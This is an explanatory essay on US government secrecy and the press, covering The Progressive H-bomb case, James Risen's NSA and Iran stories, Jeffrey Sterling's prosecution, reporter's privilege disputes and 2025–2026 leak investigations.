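Judge Warren was reluctant to use his power, and before issuing the injunction he offered both sides a five-member mediation panel of weapons scientists, people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The editors refused to negotiate over their right to publish. Warren then ordered them to account for every copy of the article and to lock up their notes, sketches and tapes, according to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

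### Public sources and usable blueprints

The magazine mainly argued that its article revealed no secrets because the information was already public. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions after seeing the diagram published with Teller's encyclopedia article. The magazine printed excerpts from both sides' statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One defense scientist predicted that if Morland's article did not appear, another reporter would soon work out the same information and write a very similar article.

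Bethe swore that the public literature did not contain the concepts Morland described. The government conceded that some pieces were public but argued that collecting them could create a new secret, and that Morland had picked out the correct pieces from many wrong ones. Warren agreed, pointing out that a writer needs skill to know which facts matter and which questions to ask.

It is difficult to judge from these statements how hard the idea was to find. A defense scientist observed that people who work with classified information may be bad at judging what outsiders can deduce. Physicists who said the answer was easy after they had read it may also have misjudged the difficulty. Rathjens's students had failed for years to find the idea, but an economics graduate found it in less than a year, so the secret seems to have been neither common knowledge nor well protected.

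The magazine and its experts also argued that the general principle in the article was not nearly enough to let a country manufacture a weapon. The builders would still have to master difficult calculations and the processing of special materials, and Morland supplied neither. The government did not really dispute this, but argued that learning the principle would save time for a country that already had the factories and scientists, and would be worth much less to anyone else.

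The rules of the case made it hard for the defense to argue about any of this. Knoll, Day and Morland refused security clearances because they would have had to promise secrecy. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could read the government's secret filings, but could not discuss them with their clients. Five university physicists signed statements for the magazine even though they could not legally read the article. Two had refused clearances on principle, and the Justice Department had denied clearances to the other three before the hearing.

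In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the editors, found a 1956 weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake, along with a later report that both sides agreed revealed all three concepts the government was trying to protect. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. On June 15 he ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, because the library had removed them when officials discovered the error. He admitted he could not tell whether foreign agents had already read them.

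He also dismissed articles that had appeared since March in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and elsewhere as vague speculation. In a June talk recorded by MPR (1979), Knoll said the court order prevented him from saying whether the *Sentinel* article was accurate.

Warren's distinction between speculation and confirmed fact makes sense, since a foreign scientist who reads ten conflicting theories still has to test them. But the lawsuit was itself a form of confirmation, a difficulty prosecutors had also faced in the *Chicago Tribune* case. A group that included three Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had in effect admitted that Morland's design was broadly right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. The Energy Department classified their letter, but several newspapers printed it.

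### A letter from a hobbyist

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons, started a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The first person whose entry the Energy Department classified would win. On August 27, 1979, he wrote an eighteen-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced about the weapon and accusing government scientists of leaking secrets without being punished. He sent copies to newspapers.

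By then the government's case was in trouble. Three judges in Chicago heard *The Progressive*'s appeal on September 13 and refused to close the hearing to the public. The government now argued that the First Amendment did not protect "technical" information. According to Knoll's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, newspapers later reported that most of the Justice Department lawyers on the case had wanted to drop it.

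On September 15 the government obtained an order forbidding *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, to print Hansen's letter. The next day *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed it in full. On September 17 the government announced that it would drop both suits because the letter's publication had left nothing to protect, but said it might still bring criminal charges (UPI, *Government drops nuclear secrets suit*, 1979). The *Chicago Tribune* ran the whole letter on September 18. The courts had kept the article out of print for 203 days when the appeals court lifted the injunction on September 28. *The Progressive* published it in November.

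Robert Gillette reported that Hansen's letter appeared to go far beyond any earlier public disclosure, but Morland found obvious errors in it and thought the government had used it as an excuse to drop the case. Knoll also believed that officials wanted to get out before the appeals court ruled against them. The government's own explanation is still plausible, because an order against one magazine achieves little when a daily newspaper has printed similar material. But by withdrawing, the government also avoided a ruling that might have struck down part of the Atomic Energy Act.

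Morland had also made errors. When he read the censored court papers after the case ended, he found that some of the ideas the government had suppressed were wrong. He used those papers, the mistakenly declassified report and Hansen's letter to write a page of corrections, which *The Progressive* printed a month after the article. Without the lawsuit, his published account would probably have been less accurate.

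Some people still thought he should have kept quiet. The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired*, a review of his 1981 book, said he might have done the cause of peace "a monstrous disservice". Experts still dispute whether any more countries have built a true hydrogen bomb since 1979. Such a slow spread does not prove publication was harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with Warren's finding of immediate damage.

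### What no appeals court decided

*The Progressive* was now free to publish but still asked the appeals court to rule. Its lawyers warned that the government could avoid review indefinitely by dropping each case once the information appeared elsewhere. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and its entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) contains no opinion on the merits.

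No appeals court therefore decided whether the injunction clause is constitutional when the government uses it against the press, whether Congress can make a private person's own deductions secret, or whether technical information falls outside the First Amendment. Other judges may follow Warren's opinion if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures, which removed another chance to test the law.

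*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a December 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined Restricted Data together with secret patents and private research on codes, but Congress left the statute unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists had already told Warren that similar conflicts could arise over genetic engineering, and Congress could try to give AI research a legal status like that of Restricted Data. The government can still threaten a publisher with section 2280, and the publisher would have to risk being barred from publishing for months to find out whether the threat is lawful.

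### Secrets that a second person can find

Together with the Pentagon Papers decision, Warren's ruling suggests that judges are readier to stop a technical description than a political history. Warren was only one trial judge, and the Pentagon Papers decision came from the Supreme Court, but his reasons would appeal to other judges. A reader can use a technical description to build something, and a judge can believe that public debate doesn't need it. Even *The Washington Post*, which had fought the government in 1971, urged *The Progressive* to cut the disputed passages, and Daniel Ellsberg told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

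However, Knoll wanted to show that the official secrets were not secret, and readers could not check that claim if the article left out the details.

A court order is also a poor way to protect a scientific idea, because anyone with enough patience and the right hints can rediscover the general principle of a weapon. The injunction bound the magazine and the people working with it, but it could not stop Hansen from thinking about the same problem. The Vietnam study had to be leaked because it contained presidents' private decisions, which nobody could have worked out independently.

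Hansen's discovery was only partly independent. He had not seen Morland's article, but he knew from the lawsuit that an amateur had succeeded, and he drew on the report from the Los Alamos library. By suing, the government revealed that the secret could be worked out from public sources, which probably made it come out sooner.

Rediscovery is less of a threat to secrets that take more than reasoning to reproduce. Reproducing test measurements and manufacturing methods may require a laboratory, years of work and a great deal of money, so the people who have them can keep them secret much longer. Insiders had kept a full account of the hydrogen bomb's basic idea, which dates from 1951, out of print for twenty-eight years, but a newspaper published Hansen's version within six months of the first injunction.

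## James Risen's two stories on secret programs, 2003 to 2015

In 2003 *The New York Times* dropped its reporter James Risen's story about a CIA operation against Iran's nuclear program. The next year it held a story by Risen and Eric Lichtblau about the National Security Agency (NSA) wiretapping Americans without warrants. White House officials had asked the paper not to publish either story, but no court had ordered it not to. The wiretapping story appeared in December 2005, more than thirteen months after the editors first turned it down. The Iran story appeared only in Risen's January 2006 book. Prosecutors charged nobody with leaking the wiretapping program to the *Times*. In the Iran case, they spent seven years trying to make Risen testify, and a former CIA officer, Jeffrey Sterling, was convicted of leaking details of the operation and sent to prison.

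Risen's own article, *The Biggest Secret* (The Intercept, 2018), gives the fullest account of the editors' decisions. He was a party to the dispute, but he questioned most of the editors again for it and reported where their memories differ from his.

### Ten minutes at a front door

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The agency also collected the phone and email records of millions of people. A 1978 law required the agency to get approval from a secret court before eavesdropping on Americans. Only a few officials and congressional leaders knew that it had stopped seeking that approval.

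In the spring of 2004 a source told Risen that something very big and secret was going on, but was too nervous to say what. Late that summer, at the source's front door, the source told him the whole story in about ten minutes. Another source confirmed it and explained the technical side. Lichtblau, who sat at the next desk and covered the Justice Department, had heard that officials there were ignoring the rules on warrants.

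That fall Risen bluffed his way into a phone call with the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, and read him the opening of a draft. Hayden gasped, said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective, and soon hung up. The call all but confirmed the story, though it also alerted the government to it. Within days Hayden asked Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, not to run the story.

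### What officials told the editors

Officials argued mainly that the story would alert terrorists that they might be under surveillance. They called the program the crown jewel of counterterrorism and said it had stopped attacks. They also falsely assured the editors that the NSA was collecting only records of who had contacted whom, and that it got a warrant before listening to a call or reading an email.

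The acting CIA director, John McLaughlin, would not admit that the program existed and said only that if it did, newspapers should not report on it. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, admitted to some qualms but insisted that disclosure would be too dangerous. He did not mention that he and several other senior officials had nearly resigned over parts of the program earlier that year. Hayden invited Taubman, without the reporters, to meet the people who ran the program, and Taubman promised not to pass on the technical details. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Taubman to say that she and her colleagues in both parties supported the program.

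A week or two before the November 2004 presidential election, Bill Keller, the executive editor, first refused to publish the story. He doubted the sources' claim that the program was illegal. Risen warned him that a key source might take the story elsewhere if it did not run before the vote, which made Keller suspect the source had a political motive. Keller said he did not want the election to affect his decision, and Risen answered that holding the story could also affect the election. In December Taubman rejected a revised version.

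Lichtblau then had to cover the debate in Congress over renewing the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks. He knew the president had already bypassed the limits Congress was arguing about. When he heard Harman call for tighter limits, he followed her into a corridor and asked how she could reconcile that with the NSA program. She told him not to discuss it there, because her aides did not know about the program.

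### The book and the injunction

Risen went on leave to write a book, *State of War*, and put both stories in it. When he told the paper in the late summer or fall of 2005, Taubman accused him of insubordination. Taubman thought the paper and Risen owned the wiretapping story jointly, and that Risen had no right to publish it alone. After weeks of argument, the editors agreed to reopen the story, and Risen agreed to take it out of the book if they turned it down again, though he knew it was already too late to remove the chapter.

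The reporters gradually persuaded Keller and Taubman that officials had misled them about the warrants. Lichtblau also found a source who said some officials feared prosecution for their part in the program. In early December Keller told the White House he would publish. Bush then met him, Taubman and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, in the Oval Office and warned Sulzberger that he would have "blood on [his] hands".

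A few days later, when the editors still had not set a publication date, a source told Lichtblau that the White House had considered asking a court to block the story. The editors told officials the story was coming, put it online soon afterward, and printed it on December 16.

Keller says he began to change his mind when he realized officials had not been honest with him. But Jill Abramson, the managing editor, had also told him that they "would look like idiots" if the book came out while the paper was still holding the story. The new reporting gave Keller good reasons to publish, but without the book he might never have looked at the story again.

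Bush soon confirmed the wiretapping, and the Senate put off its vote on the Patriot Act. In August 2006 a federal judge ruled the program unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. The administration put the wiretapping under the secret court's authority in January 2007, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that permitted much of it. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported that most intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble citing specific successes that came directly from the program. That casts doubt on what Hayden and others had told the editors.

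The FBI looked for the reporters' sources for years. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, said publicly in 2008 that he had called the *Times*, but the department never charged him. In 2013 Edward Snowden took a much larger story, his NSA documents, to other journalists, partly because the *Times* had delayed publishing this one. After Snowden's disclosures, Taubman said he would have decided differently in 2004 if he had known how large the surveillance was.

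### When to hold a story

In early 1975 the CIA's director, William Colby, asked editors not to report on the *Glomar Explorer*. The ship had raised only part of a sunken Soviet submarine, and the agency wanted to go back for the rest that summer. After the *Los Angeles Times* printed a partial and garbled account on February 7, Colby contacted the major newspapers, magazines and networks one by one. They agreed to wait, provided that all could publish if anyone did. The columnist Jack Anderson told the story on the radio on March 18, the others followed at once, and the CIA never made the second attempt.

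Colby wanted silence for a few months to protect one mission against a foreign navy. The NSA program had no end date, so the argument officials made for secrecy in 2004 would have applied equally well ten years later.

The best reason to hold a story is that an editor can publish it later but can never take it back. Editors also know much less about the danger than officials do. Keller said that when officials show you the operation and say that lives are at risk, "you take them seriously." By December 2005, the reporters knew more about officials' own legal doubts than they had a year earlier.

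But the story would embarrass the same officials who described the danger. Because they briefed the editors off the record, Keller and Taubman could not repeat what they had heard to the two reporters best able to spot the falsehoods. The delay also covered a presidential election and most of a debate in Congress, and nobody could hold those again with the facts known. Terrorists already knew that the United States could tap their phones, but neither they nor the public knew that it was doing so without warrants. The *Times* could leave out any technical details that might have helped terrorists, and it did omit some.

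Risen had agreed to such requests himself. About a year before the 2001 attacks, he learned that CIA officers were in Afghanistan meeting the rebel leader Ahmed Shah Massoud to seek his help against Osama bin Laden. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Risen that a story would endanger the officers, so Risen held it. He later wondered whether publishing might have started a debate about how hard the government was trying to catch bin Laden. Still, Tenet had described a believable danger to a few people in a particular place, so Risen's decision seems easier to defend than Keller's.

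An unpublished story can still change what an agency does. In late 2002 the *Times* agreed not to report that the CIA was holding prisoners at a secret site in Thailand. A Senate report later found that the agency decided to close the site partly because the newspaper knew about it. The public did not learn of the site at the time, and the CIA went on holding prisoners in other countries.

### Blueprints for Iran

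The Iran story was about an operation that Risen called Merlin. The CIA had obtained Russian blueprints for part of a nuclear weapon, and American scientists had put flaws in them. A Russian working for the agency was to offer them to Iran, which the CIA hoped would waste years building a bomb that did not work. According to Risen, the Russian spotted a flaw almost immediately. He feared that the Iranians would too, so he enclosed a letter warning them of problems in the design. Risen argued that the operation might have helped Iran, because its scientists could have separated the good parts of the design from the bad.

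Risen told the CIA on April 3, 2003 that he planned to publish. The White House replied on April 30, according to a Justice Department filing cited by the New York Review of Books. That day Tenet and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, met Risen and Abramson, who then ran the Washington bureau, and said the story would compromise national security and endanger the Russian's life. Rice told Risen to forget the story, destroy his notes and never make another call about it. She said operations like this were an alternative to going to war over such weapons, as the United States had just done in Iraq. Tenet also answered Risen's questions and confirmed the story, disputing only that the CIA had mismanaged the operation.

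The paper told the officials it would not publish the story. Abramson recalls that Howell Raines, then the executive editor, and his deputy gave her "a swift no", but Raines says he never heard about the meeting. Keller also declined to publish it after he took over that summer.

The government had a better argument here than it did over the wiretapping. One man was at risk, the target was a foreign weapons program, and the dispute was about the CIA's competence rather than whether it had broken the law. But American intelligence on Iraq's weapons had just proved badly wrong, so readers had good reason to wonder how well the CIA was dealing with Iran's weapons program.

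In the last days before the book came out, the White House counsel, Harriet Miers, suggested that a CIA lawyer ask the head of the publisher's parent company to stop publication. The lawyer decided not to call. The publisher refused to let officials see the book in advance, and the government never went to court to block it.

### Seven calls and twenty-seven emails

Sterling had joined the CIA in 1993 and supervised the Russian from late 1998 to May 2000. In August 2001 he sued the agency for racial discrimination. The agency dismissed him a few months later, and he later fought its censors over his memoirs. On March 5, 2003, he took his concerns about the operation to two staff members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as the law allowed. One of them later said that Sterling had threatened to go to the press, though it was unclear whether he meant about the operation or about his lawsuit.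 That account became evidence for the prosecution.

The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2013) sets out much of the rest:

- Phone records showed seven calls from Sterling to Risen between February 27 and March 29, 2003.
- On March 10 Sterling emailed Risen about a news report on Iran's nuclear program and asked, "quite interesting, don't you think?"
- After Sterling moved in with friends in Missouri that summer, there were nineteen calls between their home number and the *Times*'s Washington office. The friends said that they had made none of them.
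- Investigators recovered twenty-seven emails between the two men from the computer Sterling had used there. Several indicated that they were meeting and exchanging information.
- Risen's chapter told much of the story from the point of view of the Russian's CIA supervisor. It described two classified meetings, and Sterling was the only person who had attended both.

A former intelligence official also told the grand jury that Risen had named Sterling as his source. Sterling's girlfriend at the time could testify that he had pointed out the book in a shop and told her, without opening it, that chapter nine was about his work.

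None of the calls or emails in the prosecutors' evidence described the operation. Sterling denied being the source, and he had other reasons to talk to Risen, who had written about his discrimination suit in 2002. Prosecutors argued that few people knew the details in the chapter, and that only Sterling seemed to combine that knowledge with a grievance and regular contact with Risen. According to Risen, they built this case without subpoenaing his phone records, though they obtained the records of people he talked to and his own credit, bank and travel records.

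A jury in Alexandria, Virginia, convicted Sterling on nine counts on January 26, 2015. In May, Judge Leonie Brinkema sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, well below what the federal guidelines recommended. A few weeks earlier, David Petraeus, a former CIA director, had received two years' probation and a fine for mishandling notebooks of classified information that he had lent to his biographer.

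### From Branzburg to Sterling

Prosecutors had also wanted Risen to name his source under oath. The Bush administration subpoenaed him to testify before a grand jury in January 2008. The Obama administration did the same in 2010, and in 2011 it subpoenaed him to testify at Sterling's trial. Risen refused each time, claiming a reporter's privilege, and Brinkema largely sided with him.

The Supreme Court has ruled on that privilege only once, in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter, had watched people make hashish, and two other journalists had reported on the Black Panther Party. All three resisted testifying before grand juries. They argued that the government should first have to show that a reporter had relevant information, that it could not get the information elsewhere, and that its need was compelling enough to outweigh the harm to the press. Justice Byron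 White, writing for five justices, rejected that test and held that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions like anyone else, unless officials are acting in bad faith or trying to harass them.

Justice Lewis Powell, the fifth vote, joined White's opinion but added that courts should strike a "proper balance" in each case between press freedom and the duty to testify. Lawyers have disputed ever since whether his opinion narrows White's. Many lower courts have relied on it to give reporters a qualified privilege, especially in civil suits. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter’s Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), no federal appeals court appears to recognize that privilege before a grand jury unless the subpoena was issued in bad faith. Judith Miller of the *Times* spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to tell a grand jury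 who had talked to her about Valerie Plame, a covert CIA officer. She testified after her source released her from her promise of confidentiality.

Brinkema used the three-part test and found that the government already had enough evidence against Sterling. The Fourth Circuit reversed her 2–1 in July 2013. Chief Judge William Traxler wrote that *Branzburg* applies to trials as well as grand juries. Risen was an eyewitness because the alleged crime was the conversation itself. He could not refuse to testify for fear of incriminating himself, because the government had given him immunity.

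Traxler also declined to create a privilege like the one that protects psychotherapists and their patients. He reasoned that a patient wants to keep the conversation private, whereas Risen had published what his source told him and wanted to hide only the source's identity.

Judge Roger Gregory dissented. He would have kept the three-part test but, in national security cases, also considered how much harm the leak did and how newsworthy it was. A reporter who passed the test could then still lose if the leak had done great harm and told the public little. Gregory thought that the state of Iran's nuclear program was plainly newsworthy and that the government had not clearly explained the harm. Brinkema had refused to consider newsworthiness because doing so would make a judge into an "editor-in-chief". Gregory replied that judges already assess the news value of speech in other cases. He admitted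 that a source could not know in advance how a judge would rule, but he thought the law should discourage leaks that do serious harm without a greater benefit.

Traxler's reading of *Branzburg* is hard to fault, since White had rejected the test that Brinkema used. But Gregory was right that prosecutors could make a reasonably strong case without Risen, and they later won without calling him.

In October the full court declined to rehear the case. In the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (2013), Gregory pointed out that forty-nine states and the District of Columbia recognized some form of the privilege. The Supreme Court refused to take the case in June 2014. By then the case was attracting wide publicity, and Attorney General Eric Holder said that while he was in office, no reporter would go to jail for doing their job. Holder also tightened the department's rules on subpoenas to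 journalists, which later administrations have changed. At a hearing in January 2015, Risen refused to say which passages in his book came from classified information. When prosecutors asked if he would go to jail rather than name his sources, he said yes, and they let him go.

### Catherine Herridge and the shield bill

Courts have usually protected reporters more in civil suits than in criminal cases, because their testimony isn't needed to solve a crime. Catherine Herridge's case tests how far that protection goes. In 2017, while at Fox News, she reported on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online school in Virginia that received Pentagon money. The government never charged Chen. She sued several federal agencies for leaking her private information and subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had leaked it.

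The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chen v. FBI* (2024) covers the dispute to November 2026. Judge Christopher Cooper accepted that Herridge had a qualified privilege but found that Chen had overcome it, because the source's name was essential to her claim and she had first tried to get it from other people. In February 2024 he held Herridge in contempt and fined her $800 a day, but suspended the fine while she appealed. She lost her appeal in September 2025. On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to keep the fine on hold, although the Columbia Journalism Review reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have done so. Herridge paid $14,400 before Cooper suspended the fine again in August and had the money returned.

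Herridge has asked the Supreme Court to hear her case. Judith Miller, who went to jail in 2005, wrote in City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What’s at Stake for Investigative Journalism* on December 2, 2026 that the justices were expected to decide that week whether to take it. In *The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources*, Stern (2026) warns that if they refuse, the fines will resume and Cooper could eventually send Herridge to jail. Stern, who works for a press freedom group, thinks it absurd to sacrifice a source's confidentiality for damages that could be as low as $1,000. But Chen has a serious argument too. If officials did break the law by smearing Chen, Herridge may be the only person who can prove it.

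Some media lawyers did not want Risen to take his case to the Supreme Court in 2014, because they feared the justices would make the law worse for every reporter.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The PRESS Act would bar federal officials, with narrow exceptions for emergencies such as terrorism, from forcing journalists to identify their sources or getting that information from phone and internet companies. The House passed it without opposition in January 2024. That November Donald Trump, then president-elect, told Republicans to kill it, and in December Senator Tom Cotton blocked it. Cotton had written to the *Times* in 2006, as an Army officer in Iraq, that Risen, Lichtblau and Keller belonged in jail. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had still not passed a federal shield law, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How Do We Aggressively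 Lobby for Press Freedom Legislation* listed the PRESS Act among reforms for a future Congress.

The act would have spared Risen seven years of subpoenas, but it probably would not have protected Sterling. Investigators could still have examined Sterling's own phone records, and they found the emails on a computer he had used.

### Sixteen cases in forty years

Leak investigations used to be a formality. The FBI gave them code names and then closed them. According to a June 2003 memo on BRAIN STORM, an inquiry into an earlier story by Risen, agents had followed every lead and found "no viable suspect". Risen thinks the Plame investigation changed this, because it made the prosecutor famous and did the government little harm. Electronic records also made sources much easier to find.

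The table counts Espionage Act cases over disclosures to the press or WikiLeaks, by the president in office when prosecutors first brought the charges.

| President | Cases | Defendants and sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 1 | Samuel Morison, convicted in 1985: 2 years |
| George H. W. Bush and Clinton | 0 | |
| George W. Bush | 1 | Lawrence Franklin, the Pentagon official in the AIPAC case: more than 12 years, later cut to 10 months' house arrest |
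| Obama | 8 | Shamai Leibowitz: 20 months; Thomas Drake: probation; Chelsea Manning: 35 years, later shortened; Stephen Kim: 13 months; Jeffrey Sterling: 42 months; John Kiriakou: 30 months; Donald Sachtleben: 43 months for the leak; Edward Snowden: never tried |
| Trump, first term | 6 | Reality Winner: 63 months; Terry Albury: 4 years; Joshua Schulte: 40 years, partly for other crimes; Daniel Hale: 45 months; Henry Frese: 30 months; Julian Assange: 62 months |
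| Biden | 0 | |

Other counts differ slightly. The AIPAC case was mostly about lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat, Assange was a publisher, and Drake and Kiriakou pleaded guilty to other offenses after prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges. Under Biden, prosecutors did charge two men whose leaks appeared on social media. One, Jack Teixeira, received a fifteen-year prison sentence for posting military secrets in an online chat group.

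Eleven of the sixteen cases ended in prison terms of thirteen months to a little over five years. Manning and Schulte, who received much longer sentences, had each given WikiLeaks a huge number of files. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, so juries have rarely heard a leak case.

### Why motive is no defense

A leaker who goes to trial usually cannot tell the jury why he leaked. Section 793 requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted willfully, but they do not have to prove his purpose. Morison argued that Congress had meant the law for spies and not for people who give information to the press. The Fourth Circuit rejected this in 1988 because the statute covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to the information. If purpose is not part of the crime, a judge can exclude evidence about it as irrelevant. When Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at his trial in 1973 why he had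 copied the Pentagon Papers, the prosecutor objected and the judge did not let Ellsberg answer.

One reason for this rule is that a sincere official who misjudges a secret can get people killed as easily as a malicious one. Millions of people hold clearances, and if good intentions were a defense, each of them could decide what to declassify. The government would also have to reveal more secrets in court to show that the leaker was wrong.

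But the rule treats an official who exposes a crime the same as one who leaks out of spite. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, yet a defendant who says they did so may never get to argue this to a jury. Congress could allow a narrower defense for people who reveal serious illegality after trying lawful channels. Until it does, motive matters mainly at sentencing. Hale, who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, pleaded guilty and explained his reasons in a letter to the judge. Prosecutors wanted nine years, and the judge gave him much less.

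A public-interest defense would not have helped Sterling. He has always denied being Risen's source, and a defendant who says a leak was justified has to admit leaking.

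## Leak investigations and Pentagon access rules, 2025 and 2026

On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, computers and other devices. They wanted evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor they had arrested six days earlier. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026) calls this the first search of a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation. The Justice Department also subpoenaed reporters at three newspapers that year and then withdrew the subpoenas. Yet in the two leak cases of 2026 with the most detailed public evidence, investigators identified their suspects mainly from workplace records.

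### Rules the department writes for itself

There is no federal shield law, so the main limit on seizing reporters' records has been the Justice Department's own regulations, which attorneys general have rewritten several times. In 2021 the department disclosed that during Donald Trump's first term it had secretly obtained the phone records of reporters at the *Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN. Attorney General Merrick Garland responded by barring prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants against reporters doing their ordinary work. He made the ban a formal regulation in 2022.

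Pam Bondi, attorney general at the start of Trump's second term, repealed it on April 25, 2025. Her replacement policy took effect on May 1. It restored all three tools for finding officials who make "unauthorized disclosures" to journalists, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026). It applies to leaks of unclassified information as well as secrets. Bondi justified the change partly by citing a leak of intelligence assessments about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and a leak about a personnel matter, a senior Pentagon official being placed on leave.

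Bondi's rules kept some limits. They describe subpoenas and warrants against the press as "extraordinary measures, not standard investigatory practices." A warrant needs approval from officials up to and including the attorney general, and investigators are supposed to use methods such as keyword searches to avoid unrelated reporting. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that Bondi said the department would use these powers only as a last resort. But reporters cannot enforce the rules in court, and the attorney general, who approves the warrants, can also change the rules.

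The administration also pursued leaks unrelated to national security. Several departments gave employees polygraph tests. After news leaked that the Office of Personnel Management was considering hiring a driver for agency directors, officials there immediately started looking for the source.

### A statute about newsroom searches

Congress set a firmer limit in 1980 with the Privacy Protection Act, a response to the Supreme Court's decision in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). In 1971, police had searched the offices of Stanford University's student newspaper for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers, though the paper was not suspected of any crime. The Court held that the Constitution did not forbid such a search.

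The act prohibits officials investigating a crime from searching for or seizing material that someone holds in order to publish. It covers anyone with that purpose, so an amateur with a newsletter can claim its protection. The strongest protection is for "work product", such as notes, drafts and recorded impressions. Officials may seize it only if they have probable cause to believe that the person holding it committed the crime, or if someone may otherwise die or suffer serious injury. Other "documentary materials" get somewhat less protection, and officials may also seize these if they have reason to fear that someone will destroy them. Neither category includes contraband or the fruits of a crime.

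In most other cases, officials have to use a subpoena, which a newspaper can challenge in court before it hands anything over. Agents with a warrant arrive without notice and may see the names of sources before a lawyer can object.

Under the act, officials normally cannot treat a reporter as a suspect merely for receiving or possessing the material the officials want to seize, but Congress made an exception for national defense information. Prosecutors who combine that exception with a literal reading of section 793(e) can argue that almost any reporter with a leaked defense document is a suspect and has lost the act's protection.

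The FBI used this argument in 2010 while investigating Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor. An agent seeking a warrant for the emails of James Rosen, a Fox News reporter, told a judge that Rosen was probably a co-conspirator. The Justice Department never charged Rosen. After the warrant became public in 2013, the department barred prosecutors from invoking the suspect exception when their sole purpose was to investigate someone else.

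### The missing bullet point

Perez-Lugones was 61 when agents arrested him. He had spent twenty years in the Navy and then worked for government contractors. As a systems administrator in Annapolis Junction, Maryland, he maintained classified computer networks and held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. His job let him open many intelligence reports, but investigators said it gave him no reason to read them.

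On October 31, 2025, the *Post* published an article by Natanson and three colleagues that quoted a Top Secret report on Venezuela's requests to Russia and China for security assistance, according to emptywheel's *In Indictment of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, DOJ Proves It Didn't Need to Search* (2026). The FBI began looking for the source, and an agent, Matthew Johnson, later set out its findings in his *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026). The affidavit gives the government's account, which no jury had tested when Johnson swore to it.

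The secret report ended with four bullet points, and the *Post* quoted three of them. Three days before the article appeared, Perez-Lugones had taken screenshots of the same report, pasted them into an untitled Word document and printed it. He had cropped one screenshot so badly that the fourth bullet point, the one the *Post* did not quote, was illegible. The file name did not show what he had printed, but his employer could retrieve copies of the pages.

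Johnson matched four more articles to Perez-Lugones's activity:

| *Post* article | What Perez-Lugones allegedly did first | Marking on the source material |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | Printed screenshots of a report on October 28 | Top Secret |
| November 11 | Printed a summary of intelligence reports on November 5 | Secret |
| December 8 | Printed a report on December 4 | Confidential |
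| January 6, 2026 | Viewed a report on January 5 | Secret |
| January 9 | Viewed a report on January 8 and sent information from it that day | Secret |

From December 12, agents followed him from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, including holidays. Five days later, they also began monitoring his home around the clock with a camera. They never saw him meet Natanson, so Johnson concluded that he was sending her the material electronically. On January 7, investigators watched him copy from a classified screen onto a yellow notepad at his workplace and drive home mid-morning with a page.

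Agents stopped him outside his home on January 8. He agreed to an interview and unlocked his phone. They found a chat with Natanson on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and a contact entry that identified her as a *Post* reporter. The two had set their messages to disappear after a day, but the most recent ones were still there, along with two files containing classified information. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*, he had followed one document with the message "I'm going quiet for a bit", to see whether anyone started asking questions. Agents also found a Secret report in a lunch box in his car. Investigators had seen him remove the classification markings from it at his desk.

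American forces had attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, five days before the arrest. A prosecutor told the court that Perez-Lugones had told agents he was angry about "recent government activity" and had admitted mishandling classified information, according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026). On January 22, a grand jury indicted him on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it.

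AlterNet's *Navy veteran accused of leaking classified info released by judge* reports that Judge Michael Maddox released Perez-Lugones to home detention in May and barred him from using any device connected to the internet. Maddox called the alleged leaks "extremely grave" but did not think Perez-Lugones was a danger to society.

### The search of Natanson's home

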